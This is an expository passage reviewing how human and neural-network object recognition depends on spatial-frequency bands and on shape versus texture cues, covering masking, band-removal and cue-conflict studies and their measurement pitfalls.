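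Yet people can use those other frequencies if they have to. Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999), in *Identification of band-pass filtered letters and faces by human and ideal observers*, filtered letters to leave only one octave and compared people with an ideal observer. People were about equally efficient with any band from 2.2 to 35 cycles per letter height, a range of four octaves. Oruc and Landy, in *Letter identification*, contrasted this result with the narrow channel found in masking experiments. Masking probably identifies the band people rely on when the whole letter is present, which is narrower than the range they can use. Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002), in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, asked whether narrow channels are needed to explain the letter results at all. An observer who used every visible frequency might also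 do best in the middle of the range, because the contrast sensitivity function peaks there.

The channel also moves with the size of the letter. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* reports masking results for several fonts and alphabets at sizes from 0.07 to 10 degrees. If people always used the same parts of a letter, the channel's frequency would rise in proportion to the density of the strokes. It rises only as the 2/3 power, which Young and Smithson write as

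$$\frac{f_{\text{channel}}}{10} = \left(\frac{f_{\text{stroke}}}{10}\right)^{2/3}$$

with both frequencies counted per degree. Their own letters were 1 degree across and had 1.57 strokes per degree, so the formula gives a channel at 2.91 cycles per degree, or 2.91 cycles per letter. For the same letters at 2 degrees, the stroke density halves and the channel drops to 1.83 cycles per degree, which is 3.67 cycles per letter. Doubling the size thus moves the channel a third of an octave towards finer parts of the letter.

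### The same test on photographs

Subramanian and colleagues applied the method to photographs and networks. They took 1,100 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 16 broad categories such as bear, bicycle, knife and truck. They converted the pictures to greyscale and cut their contrast to 20 percent, so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white. To each picture they added noise in one of seven octave-wide bands, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16. Since the band doesn't matter when the standard deviation is 0, this makes 29 conditions, with 30 to 40 pictures in each.

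Fourteen people did the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They saw one picture at a time and clicked one of 16 category buttons, with no time limit. The 76 networks classified the same pictures. Each network outputs probabilities for 1,000 finer categories, so Subramanian and colleagues averaged these within each of the 16 broad categories and took the category with the highest average as the network's answer.

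For each band, the threshold is the noise strength at which accuracy drops to 50 percent. Subramanian and colleagues turned it into a number of steps. A band scores 4 if the weakest noise (0.02) is enough to reach the threshold, 3 if it takes 0.04, and so on down to 0 if even the strongest noise is not enough. A high score means that noise in that band does a lot of damage. They then fitted a bell-shaped Gaussian curve to the seven scores:

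$$f(x) = A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here *x* counts octaves upwards from 1.75 cycles per image, *A* is the height of the curve, μ its centre and σ its spread. The bandwidth is the width of the curve at half its height. To find it, set the exponential to one half:

$$\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \ln 2, \qquad |x-\mu| = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2} = \sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$$

The curve falls to half its height at a distance of σ√(ln 4), or about 1.177σ, on each side of the centre, so its full width at half height is about 2.355σ. For people, σ was 0.425 octaves, which gives a width of 2 × 0.425 × 1.177 = 1.0 octave. The centre of their curve, μ, was 4.5 octaves above 1.75 cycles per image, or 39.6 cycles per image.

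Subramanian and colleagues report network bandwidths from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves, so every network had a channel more than twice as wide as the human one. Noise at coarse and fine frequencies that left people unaffected made the networks fail. The supplement to the paper gives the fitted σ and μ for each network, from which anyone can compute the widths and centres:

| Observer | σ (octaves) | Width (octaves) | Centre (cycles per image) |
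|---|---|---|---|
| People, averaged | 0.42 | 1.0 | 39.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2, trained with extra unlabelled pictures | 0.97 | 2.3 | 32 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 1.49 | 3.5 | 34 |
| ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network | 1.69 | 4.0 | 39 |
| ResNet-50 after adversarial training (ε = 0.25) | 2.72 | 6.4 | 30 |

ResNet-50's channel has almost the same centre as people's and differs only in width. The supplement doesn't quite match the main text, which gives ViT-B as the narrowest network, at 2.30 octaves, and the maximum width as 5.98. Either way, the widest channels reach the limits of the test. The centres of the lowest and highest noise bands are six octaves apart, so a fitted width of six octaves means that noise seriously impaired recognition at nearly every frequency tested. Any larger width is an extrapolation beyond the data. For networks with such wide channels, it is safer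 to report "no narrow channel found" than a number.

### How well the data fix the human width

The human figure of 1.00 octave is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. A curve with height 4, centre 4.5 and σ = 0.425 passes through a score of 2 at 28 and 56 cycles and through almost exactly 0 in the other five bands. Its peak lies between those two bands, and its width equals the distance between them. If the human scores were whole steps (as seems likely, since six different networks in the supplement have identical fits), other curves fit about as well. One with height 8 and a width of 0.7 octaves passes through the same points, and one with height 2.8 and a width of 1.4 octaves comes within about a seventh of a step of each.

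Subramanian and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person separately, and the resulting bandwidths averaged 1.43 octaves, with a spread of 0.54. By that average, the narrowest network's band is 1.6 times as wide as the human band, so the claim that every network's band is at least twice as wide no longer holds. Most of the networks' bands would still be far wider than the human band.

The step scale causes a subtler problem. An observer whom noise disrupts more in every band will get a wider channel, even if the relative importance of the bands is the same. Suppose a person's thresholds and those of a network that is four times as sensitive to noise throughout are as follows:

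| Noise band (cycles per image) | 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: threshold | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Person: score | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Network: threshold | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Network: score | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The person's scores gave a width of 1.0 octave. The best-fitting curve for the network is about 2.7 octaves wide, even though the network's thresholds are the person's divided by four. The widths differ because the test can't measure a human threshold above 0.16.

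Real networks seem to be more sensitive to noise overall. In the published fits, ResNet-50's threshold at 28 and 56 cycles is near 0.03, compared with about 0.08 for people. General fragility to noise could therefore explain some of the gap in width, though probably not all of a four-octave channel. An experimenter could separate this fragility from a wider channel by using stronger noise on pictures of even lower contrast, then counting the octaves over which the threshold stays within, say, four times its minimum.

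Subramanian and colleagues did not control how large the pictures looked, since participants used their own screens and could sit as close as they liked. If objects behave as letters do, doubling the apparent size of a picture moves the channel's centre by only a third of an octave, so differences in size would hardly affect the measured width. The limits of the eye matter more. At 60 pixels per degree, a 224-pixel picture spans 3.7 degrees, and noise at 112 cycles per image is then at 30 cycles per degree, where people need a lot of contrast to see anything. People may have ignored the finest noise because they could barely see it, in which case we can learn little from the upper edge of their channel about how they recognize objects. The same noise would be easily visible if the picture spanned 15 degrees. A laboratory replication at two or three fixed sizes would show whether visibility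 set the upper edge.

### Shape bias, robustness and adversarial training

Subramanian and colleagues then asked whether the channel correlates with two other known differences between people and networks. One is shape bias, the share of answers that follow shape when a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. A linear model using the width, centre and peak noise sensitivity of each network's channel explained 51 percent of the variance in shape bias across networks. Width alone explained 29 percent, and networks with narrower channels tended to rely more on shape. People had both the narrowest channel and the strongest shape bias, which fits this trend.

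Peak noise sensitivity is a problematic measure to use in that model because it comes from the height of the fitted curve. The human curve peaks between two bands, so people have a peak sensitivity of 1.00, compared with 0.71 for ResNet-50, even though they tolerated more noise than ResNet-50 in both bands.

The other difference is adversarial robustness. Narrower channels went with greater robustness among ordinary networks, but wider channels did among adversarially trained ones. In the adversarially trained group, the three channel properties together explained 66 percent of the variance in robustness. The networks in this group were all ResNet-50s that differed only in the size of the perturbations used in training. As the perturbations got larger, accuracy under attack rose, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell, and the channel got wider, moving further from the human width.

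The 66 percent is weaker evidence than it sounds. The series has ten networks, and according to the supplement, the three most strongly trained scored under 50 percent before any noise was added, which would make it impossible to find their thresholds. Three predictors unrelated to robustness would explain 33 percent of the variance among ten networks on average, and 50 percent among seven. The attack was also unusually strong, with a limit of 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. With a more usual limit of 4/255, or about 0.016, width and robustness were not significantly related among the adversarially trained networks. Subramanian and colleagues suspect that the weaker attack was too easy to reveal differences between these networks. Width also doesn't increase with every step up in training strength. From the weakest to the strongest training, the six widths that can be computed from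 the supplement are 4.5, 4.6, 3.9, 3.9, 4.9 and 6.4 octaves.

Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. This fits the trend among ordinary networks, but it conflicts with the only part of the study that comes close to an experiment. When developers made the same network more robust by a known method, its channel widened, so a narrow channel is evidently not necessary for adversarial robustness. It could still help against other kinds of damage, or help when a network acquires it in some other way. Finding out would require training networks toward the human band, a question covered in *Testing whether a frequency mismatch causes other differences*. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) is a recent contribution.

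The widening might also have been a side effect of the test. Adversarially trained networks do poorly on low-contrast pictures, and all the test pictures had low contrast. If a network is 55 percent correct without noise, weak noise in almost any band will push it below the 50 percent threshold, whereas a network that starts at 85 percent has to lose 35 points. Setting each network's threshold at half of its own accuracy without noise fixes this problem.

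### A re-test on 48 networks

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) applied this remedy. They also used all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set in every condition. An accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points with 50,000 pictures, compared with more than eight with 35. They scored answers against all 1,000 categories instead of 16. Their 48 networks were all ResNet-50s with different training, so differences in architecture could not produce a correlation.

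Under the old fixed threshold, the fit failed for many of these networks. It gave the standard ResNet-50 a channel 11,295 octaves wide, because every band counted as critical on the harder 1,000-way task. With thresholds set relative to each network's own accuracy, the widths ranged from 3.7 to 10.5 octaves. Adversarial training still widened the channel, from 5.7 octaves in the standard network to 7.9 at ε = 0.25, so low starting accuracy can't fully explain the widening. Above ε = 0.25, the widths no longer rose steadily, and all of them exceeded the range of the test.

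Gavrikov and Keuper found less support for the link with generalization, and conclude overall that the critical band explains it poorly. Networks with narrower channels tended to be more accurate on ordinary pictures and on pictures with everyday damage such as blur or digital noise, but less accurate under adversarial attacks. For sketches and paintings, the relation was weak. The centre of the channel did not correlate with any of the benchmarks. The networks with the narrowest channels were mostly those with the newest training recipes, which also had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, so a narrow channel may be a by-product of good training.

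Gavrikov and Keuper also compared the widths from their 1,000-category version with widths from the 16-category version for the same networks, and found no correlation. This is a serious problem for treating channel width as a fixed property of a network. If changing the set of answers reorders the networks, then a claim that one network has a more human-like channel than another applies only to one version of the test. Gavrikov and Keuper tested no people, so they have no human width to compare with those of the networks. Dividing their 5.7 octaves by Subramanian and colleagues' 1.0 would mix two different measurements.

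### Removing bands instead of masking them

A second way to find out which frequencies an observer uses is to remove some of them. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes how to do this. A Fourier transform turns the picture into a map of its frequencies, with the lowest in the middle. The experimenter draws a circle of radius *r* around the middle, then transforms the inside and the outside back into separate pictures. The inside produces a blurry picture, the outside produces one of fine edges and grain, and the two add up to the original. The experimenter then tests the network on each picture.

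According to Gavrikov and Keuper's summary of the results, networks were highly accurate on high-frequency pictures that look like noise to people, but did badly on blurry pictures that people recognize easily. The effect is more extreme for small, low-resolution images. They found a much weaker effect in their own ImageNet networks. They kept either the lowest or the highest part of the spectrum, with cutoffs at 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, and divided the average accuracy by the accuracy on intact pictures. The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.63 with low frequencies only and 0.01 with high frequencies only. The best high-frequency score among the networks was 0.13.

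These cutoffs correspond to roughly 11, 22, 34 and 45 cycles per image. The test's "high frequency" range therefore includes much or all of the band around 40 cycles in which noise disrupts people most, so readers can be misled if they take the label to mean detail that people don't use. High-pass pictures are also very faint, because most of a photograph's contrast is at low frequencies, and people can hardly make anything out without increasing the contrast. A network may fail on these pictures because they are faint and unlike its training pictures, even if the frequencies are useful to it.

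In the band-removal test, the network with the strongest adversarial training scored 0.78 on low frequencies and 0.00 on high ones, which suggests that it had come to depend on coarse structure. In the masking test, however, adversarial training made networks vulnerable to noise in more bands. Both findings can be true because noise can disrupt a network even in a band it doesn't need.

The evidence on current vision-language models also comes from band removal, including Chen's low-pass blur test. The two masking studies tested only image classifiers from 2024 or earlier, and their channel widths may not carry over to current models. A masking test on a current model would be fairly simple to run. It requires only the model's answers, the noise is strong enough to survive the rounding of pixel values, and Subramanian and colleagues have published their pictures and code. The experimenter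 would have to check how the model resizes its input, because shrinking a picture can erase the finest noise before the model processes it.

### The frequencies of adversarial perturbations

A third approach is to compute an adversarial perturbation for each of many pictures, take its Fourier transform, and average the energy at each frequency across the pictures. The resulting spectrum shows the frequencies at which small changes do the most harm. Gavrikov and Keuper, citing *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), report that the energy of attacks on ImageNet networks seems to be mainly at high frequencies. The 2019 paper also deals with noise at single frequencies, which is close to critical band masking with much narrower bands.

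*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measures a network's sensitivity at each frequency without attacking it. The method takes the Fourier transform of the input gradient, which attackers use to find the pixel changes that increase the network's error. Networks were consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, but the frequencies varied with the training pictures, the training method and the architecture.

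The type of limit placed on an attack can affect the perturbation's spectrum. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the best attack tends to change most pixels by the full amount allowed, either up or down. Where neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, the perturbation has a lot of fine detail. A fair comparison would also include the spectrum of attacks that limit total energy instead. These attacks have no simple human counterpart, since nobody can compute the gradient of a person's errors.

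### Why the three procedures can disagree

A network might learn to recognize tabby cats from either the outline or the fur. If an experimenter removes the fine detail, the network can still answer "cat" from the outline. If the experimenter instead removes the coarse structure and restores the contrast, it can still answer "cat" from the fur. Band removal would therefore suggest that neither band is necessary. But noise in the fine band puts a false texture over the fur, and the network may then answer "carpet" although the outline is intact. An attacker looking for the smallest harmful change would probably also change the fur, because faint changes to many pixels can alter a texture more easily than an outline. The results from band removal, noise and the attack would all be correct, but relying on only one could lead someone to describe the network wrongly.

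The procedures disagree for people too. Hall, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification*, measured the same three people with letters of the same size in three ways:

| Procedure | Width of the band (octaves) |
|---|---|
| Filter the letter, no noise | 0.67 |
| Filter the letter, add noise at all frequencies | 1.1 |
| Leave the letter intact, filter the noise | 2.1 |

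The widest band is three times as wide as the narrowest, although only the method changed. This difference is larger than the gap between people and the network with the narrowest band in Subramanian and colleagues' study. For the largest letters, adding noise at all frequencies also moved the centre of the band up by a factor of 1.75, which Hall and colleagues attribute to coarse noise covering the coarse parts of the letter. Noise can therefore change which frequencies a person uses, as well as reveal them. The exact widths may not generalize, because there were only three observers, all of them among the paper's authors. But whenever people are measured with one procedure and a network with another, some of the difference between them may come from the procedures.

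### Frequency shortcuts

All these measurements average over many categories, which can hide a category that a network recognizes in an unusual way. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) investigates frequency shortcuts, where a network identifies a class from a small set of frequencies. For example, the keys of a computer keyboard are regularly spaced, which produces a strong peak at one frequency. A network that classified an image as a keyboard whenever it contained that peak would be right about most keyboards, but might also classify a tiled wall as one. The network's channel could still look ordinary when averaged over 16 categories.

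The study began with artificial pictures in which the researchers controlled which frequencies distinguished the classes. Networks tended to find simple solutions, and what they learned first depended on which frequencies, low or high, were most distinctive. The search for shortcuts should therefore not be limited to fine detail. With other pictures, some shortcuts were based on texture and others on shape, depending on what made the task easiest.

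Larger networks and altered training pictures did not fully prevent frequency shortcuts. The shortcuts could also carry over to new test sets, so a network can do well on pictures from a different source while still using a shortcut. Gavrikov and Keuper were surprised to find that networks with some ability to use high frequencies generalized better on everything except adversarial attacks, and they worry that their benchmarks may share shortcuts with the training pictures. But they note that the benchmarks differ considerably from one another and are unlikely to all contain the same shortcuts.

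To check a single category, such as keyboards, an experimenter can find the few frequencies whose removal most reduces the network's accuracy on that category, then keep only those frequencies in pictures of every category. If the network still recognizes the keyboards, those frequencies are enough for it. If it also classifies buses and bears as keyboards, it has been treating those frequencies as the mark of a keyboard. Testing the other categories is more informative, because a network that used the frequencies as people might, as one clue to an arrangement of keys, should not classify a filtered picture of a bear as a keyboard.

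## Testing reliance on shape and texture

Masking and filtering experiments show which frequencies matter to a network, but not whether the network uses them for an object's outline or for its surface. The cue-conflict test separates these by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made such pictures, including a cat with an elephant's skin, and had people and networks classify them.

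### Making and scoring the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three from each category. For animals, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. A bottle has no such surface, so its texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks they planned to test classified correctly.

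They combined the pictures by style transfer, which relies on a network already trained to recognize objects. Write *Fᵢ(p)* for how strongly feature *i* in that network responds at position *p* in an image. The responses at a deep layer, together with their positions, describe the layout of the cat. To describe the elephant skin, the program computes a number for each pair of features:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

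This number is large when two features respond strongly in the same places. The sum runs over the whole image, so it doesn't matter where those places are. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its deep-layer responses are close to the cat photograph's and its values of *G* are close to the elephant skin's.

There were 1,280 pictures, five for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture. Geirhos and colleagues left 80 of them out of the score because both cues came from the same category, so 1,200 pictures with conflicting cues remained.

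Ten people saw each picture briefly, followed by a burst of noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. (The main text gives the viewing time as 300 milliseconds and the appendix as 200, but only 200 fits the appendix's total of 2,200 milliseconds per trial.) Geirhos and colleagues gave instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture, and told people that there was no right answer. For the networks, they mapped the 1,000 ImageNet categories to the same 16.

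The score is the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

People scored 95.9 percent, compared with 42.9 for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 64 percent probability of being an Indian elephant, with lemur and black swan as the next most probable labels.

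Geirhos and colleagues traced this to the training pictures. They replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a random painting, and training a ResNet-50 on these pictures raised its shape bias to 81 percent. They also tested BagNets, which can only combine information within small squares of the image. A BagNet using 9-by-9-pixel squares had the right category among its five best guesses for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10 percent when trained and tested on the repainted ones. A network can thus classify ordinary ImageNet pictures fairly well from tiny patches, without using the object's outline.

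### What the score leaves out

Suppose a model gives 90 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 1,100 others. Its shape bias is 90/(90 + 10), or 0.9, although its answers matched the shape or the texture in only 8 percent of the pictures. A model with 900 shape answers, 100 texture answers and 200 others also scores 0.9. Random guessing among the 16 categories would match one of the two in about 150 pictures, more than the first model's 100, and would score 0.5.

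A model can get a high shape bias by recognizing the shape in a few pictures and giving nonsense answers for the rest. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, credit this objection to Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*. The score is also less precise when it is based on fewer answers. The 95 percent confidence interval for a shape bias of 0.9 is roughly 0.83 to 0.94 with 100 answers and 0.88 to 0.92 with 1,000.

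Guessing can also pull the score towards one half. If a model recognizes the shape in 300 pictures, never recognizes a texture, and guesses on the other 900, its guesses will match the shape about 56 times and the texture about 56 times. Its score is then 0.86 instead of 1.

The simplest remedy is to report, alongside the shape bias, the share of pictures in which the model named either cue. This identifies the model that gave 1,100 irrelevant answers, but it doesn't explain why a score changed. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's shape bias can rise because the model has become worse at recognizing textures, which someone tracking only the shape bias would mistake for progress on shape.

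A network's measured shape bias also depends on which answers it is allowed to give. Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape in 4 percent of cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21 percent when they could choose any of their usual categories. When they were restricted to 16 categories, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. These averages correspond to shape biases of 0.16 and 0.40. Kim and colleagues consider the restriction a distortion because it can turn a network's second choice into its answer. But people also had only 16 options, so the restriction makes the networks' task more like theirs. Reporting both results can show how much a model's shape bias depends on the list.

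Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, measured shape recognition without making shape compete with texture. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model gets credit only if it names both animals correctly. With nine possible categories, guessing succeeds on about one pair in 81. BagNets, which classify images from small patches, scored between 1 and 6 percent, so such patches are evidently not enough for this task.

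Across 86 models, the correlation between this anagram score and shape bias was 0.64, so each explains about 41 percent of the variance in the other. Training on repainted pictures, adversarial training and forcing most of a network's units to stay inactive all raised shape bias substantially but barely changed the anagram score. These methods seem to have made the networks less responsive to texture without making them much better at recognizing how parts fit together. Models with similar accuracy can also have very different anagram scores. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels and one trained to match pictures with captions had ImageNet accuracies of 76 and 75 percent, but anagram scores of 24 and 78 percent.

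### Are the pictures a fair contest?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues raise three problems with the original experiment. Style transfer carries over colour and bits of contour along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape fills only part of it. Finally, people answered by clicking icons of each object's silhouette, which could have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

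Doshi and colleagues' results support the second of these. When they removed the texture from the background but kept it inside the object, shape bias rose consistently across the 86 models, by about as much as it does when a network is trained on repainted pictures. The object's shape was the same in both versions, so much of a low score can come from the background.

Kim and colleagues found a problem with the human score. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the cue-conflict pictures, kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People can hardly choose a texture over a shape if they can't tell what the texture is supposed to be, so the human score of 96 percent may partly reflect textures that networks can recognize but people can't.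 The original texture pictures did not cause this problem, because Geirhos and colleagues' participants recognized nearly all of them before the style transfer.

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer because it produces images closer to photographs than silhouettes or line drawings are. They tested those too, and networks did much worse than people, but this could have been because the networks had never seen such pictures. As a control, the researchers filled silhouettes with textures and left the background white. People still mostly chose the shape, while the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. People and networks therefore differ even without style transfer, though by a smaller amount.

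Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, which shows shape and texture in separate pictures. It has ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as brain coral. A model's sensitivity to each cue is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct category in the model's list of answers. If the correct category ranks first, second and hundredth for three pictures, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

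By this measure, a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 in the cue-conflict test. The lower figure doesn't quite refute the earlier one, because the new pictures contain no conflict and the shape and texture categories are different. The ratio compares how well a network recognizes hourglasses, for example, with how well it recognizes coral, so choosing harder coral pictures would change it. Kim and colleagues validate the benchmark partly by checking whether it matches their expectations, including that adversarial training shouldn't affect shape preference. Yet in Gavrikov and Keuper's band-removal test, the most strongly adversarially trained network depended heavily on coarse structure. The separate sensitivities to shape and texture are probably more useful than the new ratio, because they show which of the two abilities changed.

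### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that when cues conflict, an observer may simply follow the more conspicuous one, whereas removing a cue shows how much the observer needs it. They chose 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and altered them in four ways. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt the overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt the shapes of parts as well. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

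Twenty people saw one version of each photograph for 200 milliseconds and either chose from a list of written category names or clicked "not clear". Using written names avoids the problem with the icons. The networks classified the same pictures. The table shows each observer's accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of its accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Greyscale |
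|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A network that recognized a tabby only by its fur should still recognize it after shuffling. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each tile of the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels across, which is large enough to preserve the fur's texture. But the ResNet-50 with basic training kept only 28 percent of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and aren't inherently biased towards texture. The gap between the two ResNet-50s also shows that much of this reliance on local shape depends on training.

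There is good evidence that texture alone is not enough for these networks, but weaker evidence about which cue matters more, because the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter leaves 52 percent of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves 18 percent of the shape. A network could easily lose more accuracy from the shuffle just because the shuffle removes more shape than the filter removes texture.

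Comparing observers on the same alteration avoids this difficulty, and on this comparison the networks look more dependent on texture than people do. With texture reduced, people lost 2.1 percent of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20.5 percent, about ten times as much. The network also lost three times as much accuracy as people did under the 6 by 6 shuffle, so it was generally more fragile. The title of Burgert and colleagues' paper is therefore compatible with a real difference between people and this network in their use of texture.

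Part of the dispute is over how to define texture. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, which can include small shapes, as in a picture of many bottles. Burgert and colleagues define texture by repetition and fine surface detail, and count the shapes of parts as shape. A network that recognizes a leopard by clusters of rosettes could therefore be using texture under the first definition and local shape under the second. Burgert and colleagues' two measures of texture, local variance and high-frequency energy, also measure only fine variation, so the shuffled pictures get a perfect score even if the tiles cut through every rosette.

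How closely CLIP matches people depends heavily on the test. Its losses are very close to people's in all four columns of the table, but a larger CLIP model had a shape bias of about 60 percent in the cue-conflict test, far below the human score. CLIP seems to need much the same information as people but to resolve conflicts between shape and texture differently.

Developers don't always want a model to rely on shape. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of images. Those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour. A wheat field can have any outline, so a classifier that recognizes it by texture may be using the cue its developers intended.

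### How far shape and texture match frequency bands

The cue-conflict results seem to fit a simple account in which shape is low-frequency and texture is high-frequency. Blurring the test pictures raises shape bias in most models, from 0.60 to 0.96 in the OpenCLIP model that Wolff and colleagues studied most closely. Across Doshi and colleagues' 86 models, shape bias was moderately correlated (0.55) with the width of the recognition channel.

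Shape also seems to depend on high-frequency detail, such as sharp edges. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 only on repainted pictures, so that it would use shape, it became more robust to most distortions but worse with blurred pictures. On a standard benchmark, its error score for out-of-focus pictures rose from 74.7 to 88.8. If shape were only low-frequency, the training should have helped with blur. They suggest that the network had come to rely on sharp edges, which blur weakens. People can also recognize an object from the thin edges of a line drawing, without any shading.

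The bilateral filter reduces texture while preserving more of the shape than ordinary Gaussian blur does. Burgert and colleagues measured that the filter left 52 percent of the texture and 80 percent of the shape, while blur left 35 and 66 percent. Because blur also removes about a third of the shape, a drop in accuracy after blurring can't be attributed to the loss of texture alone.

Anagrams show that shape also depends on arrangement. The wolf and the elephant are made of the same 16 pieces, so the fine detail within each piece is the same in both pictures. An observer who knew only how much detail a picture has at each fine frequency couldn't tell which animal it shows.

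A test on two vision-language models separates shape from low frequency more directly. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues blended the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another and counted how often each model named the low-frequency object. InternVL-Chat 1.1 did so in 34.5 percent of its correct answers and LLaVA-NeXT 7B in 52.4 percent. These percentages depend on where the researchers divided the spectrum, but they tested both models on the same blends. InternVL had the higher shape bias in the ordinary cue-conflict test, at 68.3 percent compared with 59.2, so inferring frequency preference from shape bias would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

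### Vision-language models and the wording of the question

Gavrikov and colleagues gave vision-language models the 1,200 cue-conflict pictures with the question "Which option best describes the image?" and a list of the 16 categories. In a separate test, they asked the models for a short description of each picture. Most models classified the pictures by shape more often than by texture, but none used shape nearly as often as people do.

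| Model | Shape bias (%) | Pictures in which it named either cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8 | 72.3 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1 | 82.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4V | 47.9 | 69.8 |

InstructBLIP has the highest shape bias, but InternVL named the shape more often, in 61 percent of the pictures compared with InstructBLIP's 53 percent. These percentages come from multiplying the two columns. GPT-4V refused to answer about a tenth of the questions, and these refusals lower its figure in the second column but aren't counted in its shape bias.

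They then changed the question, asking models to "identify the primary shape" or "identify the primary texture". The texture wording usually had the larger effect. They also had a language model search for wordings that would raise or lower the score as much as possible. For InternVL, the scores ranged from 49 to 72 percent, and it named one of the two cues about as often as before. The search used the test pictures, so the wordings it found might have less effect on new pictures, though a better search might find more effective wordings.

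Ordinary rewording had almost no effect. LLaVA-NeXT 7B scored between 59.2 and 60.2 percent across five neutral versions of the question. The larger shifts therefore seem to come from asking for something different rather than from general instability in the answers.

Because none of this retrains InternVL, its internal settings, and whatever concept of a cat they contain, are the same whether its shape bias is 49 or 72 percent. The bias must therefore depend on the task as well as on what the model has learned. People's shape bias also depends on the task. It fell from 96 to about 70 percent when Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and name the texture.

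A single score from a neutral question is best read as a measure of which cue a model uses when the question doesn't specify one. Asking for the shape and the texture in separate trials, and scoring each against its own correct answer, would reveal more about what the model can do. A model that answers "cat" when asked for the shape and "elephant" when asked for the texture can recognize both cues and select the one requested. If it answers "elephant" to both, it either can't recognize the shape or can't act on the request. InternVL was somewhere in between, since about half of its correct answers still followed shape even with the most effective texture wording.

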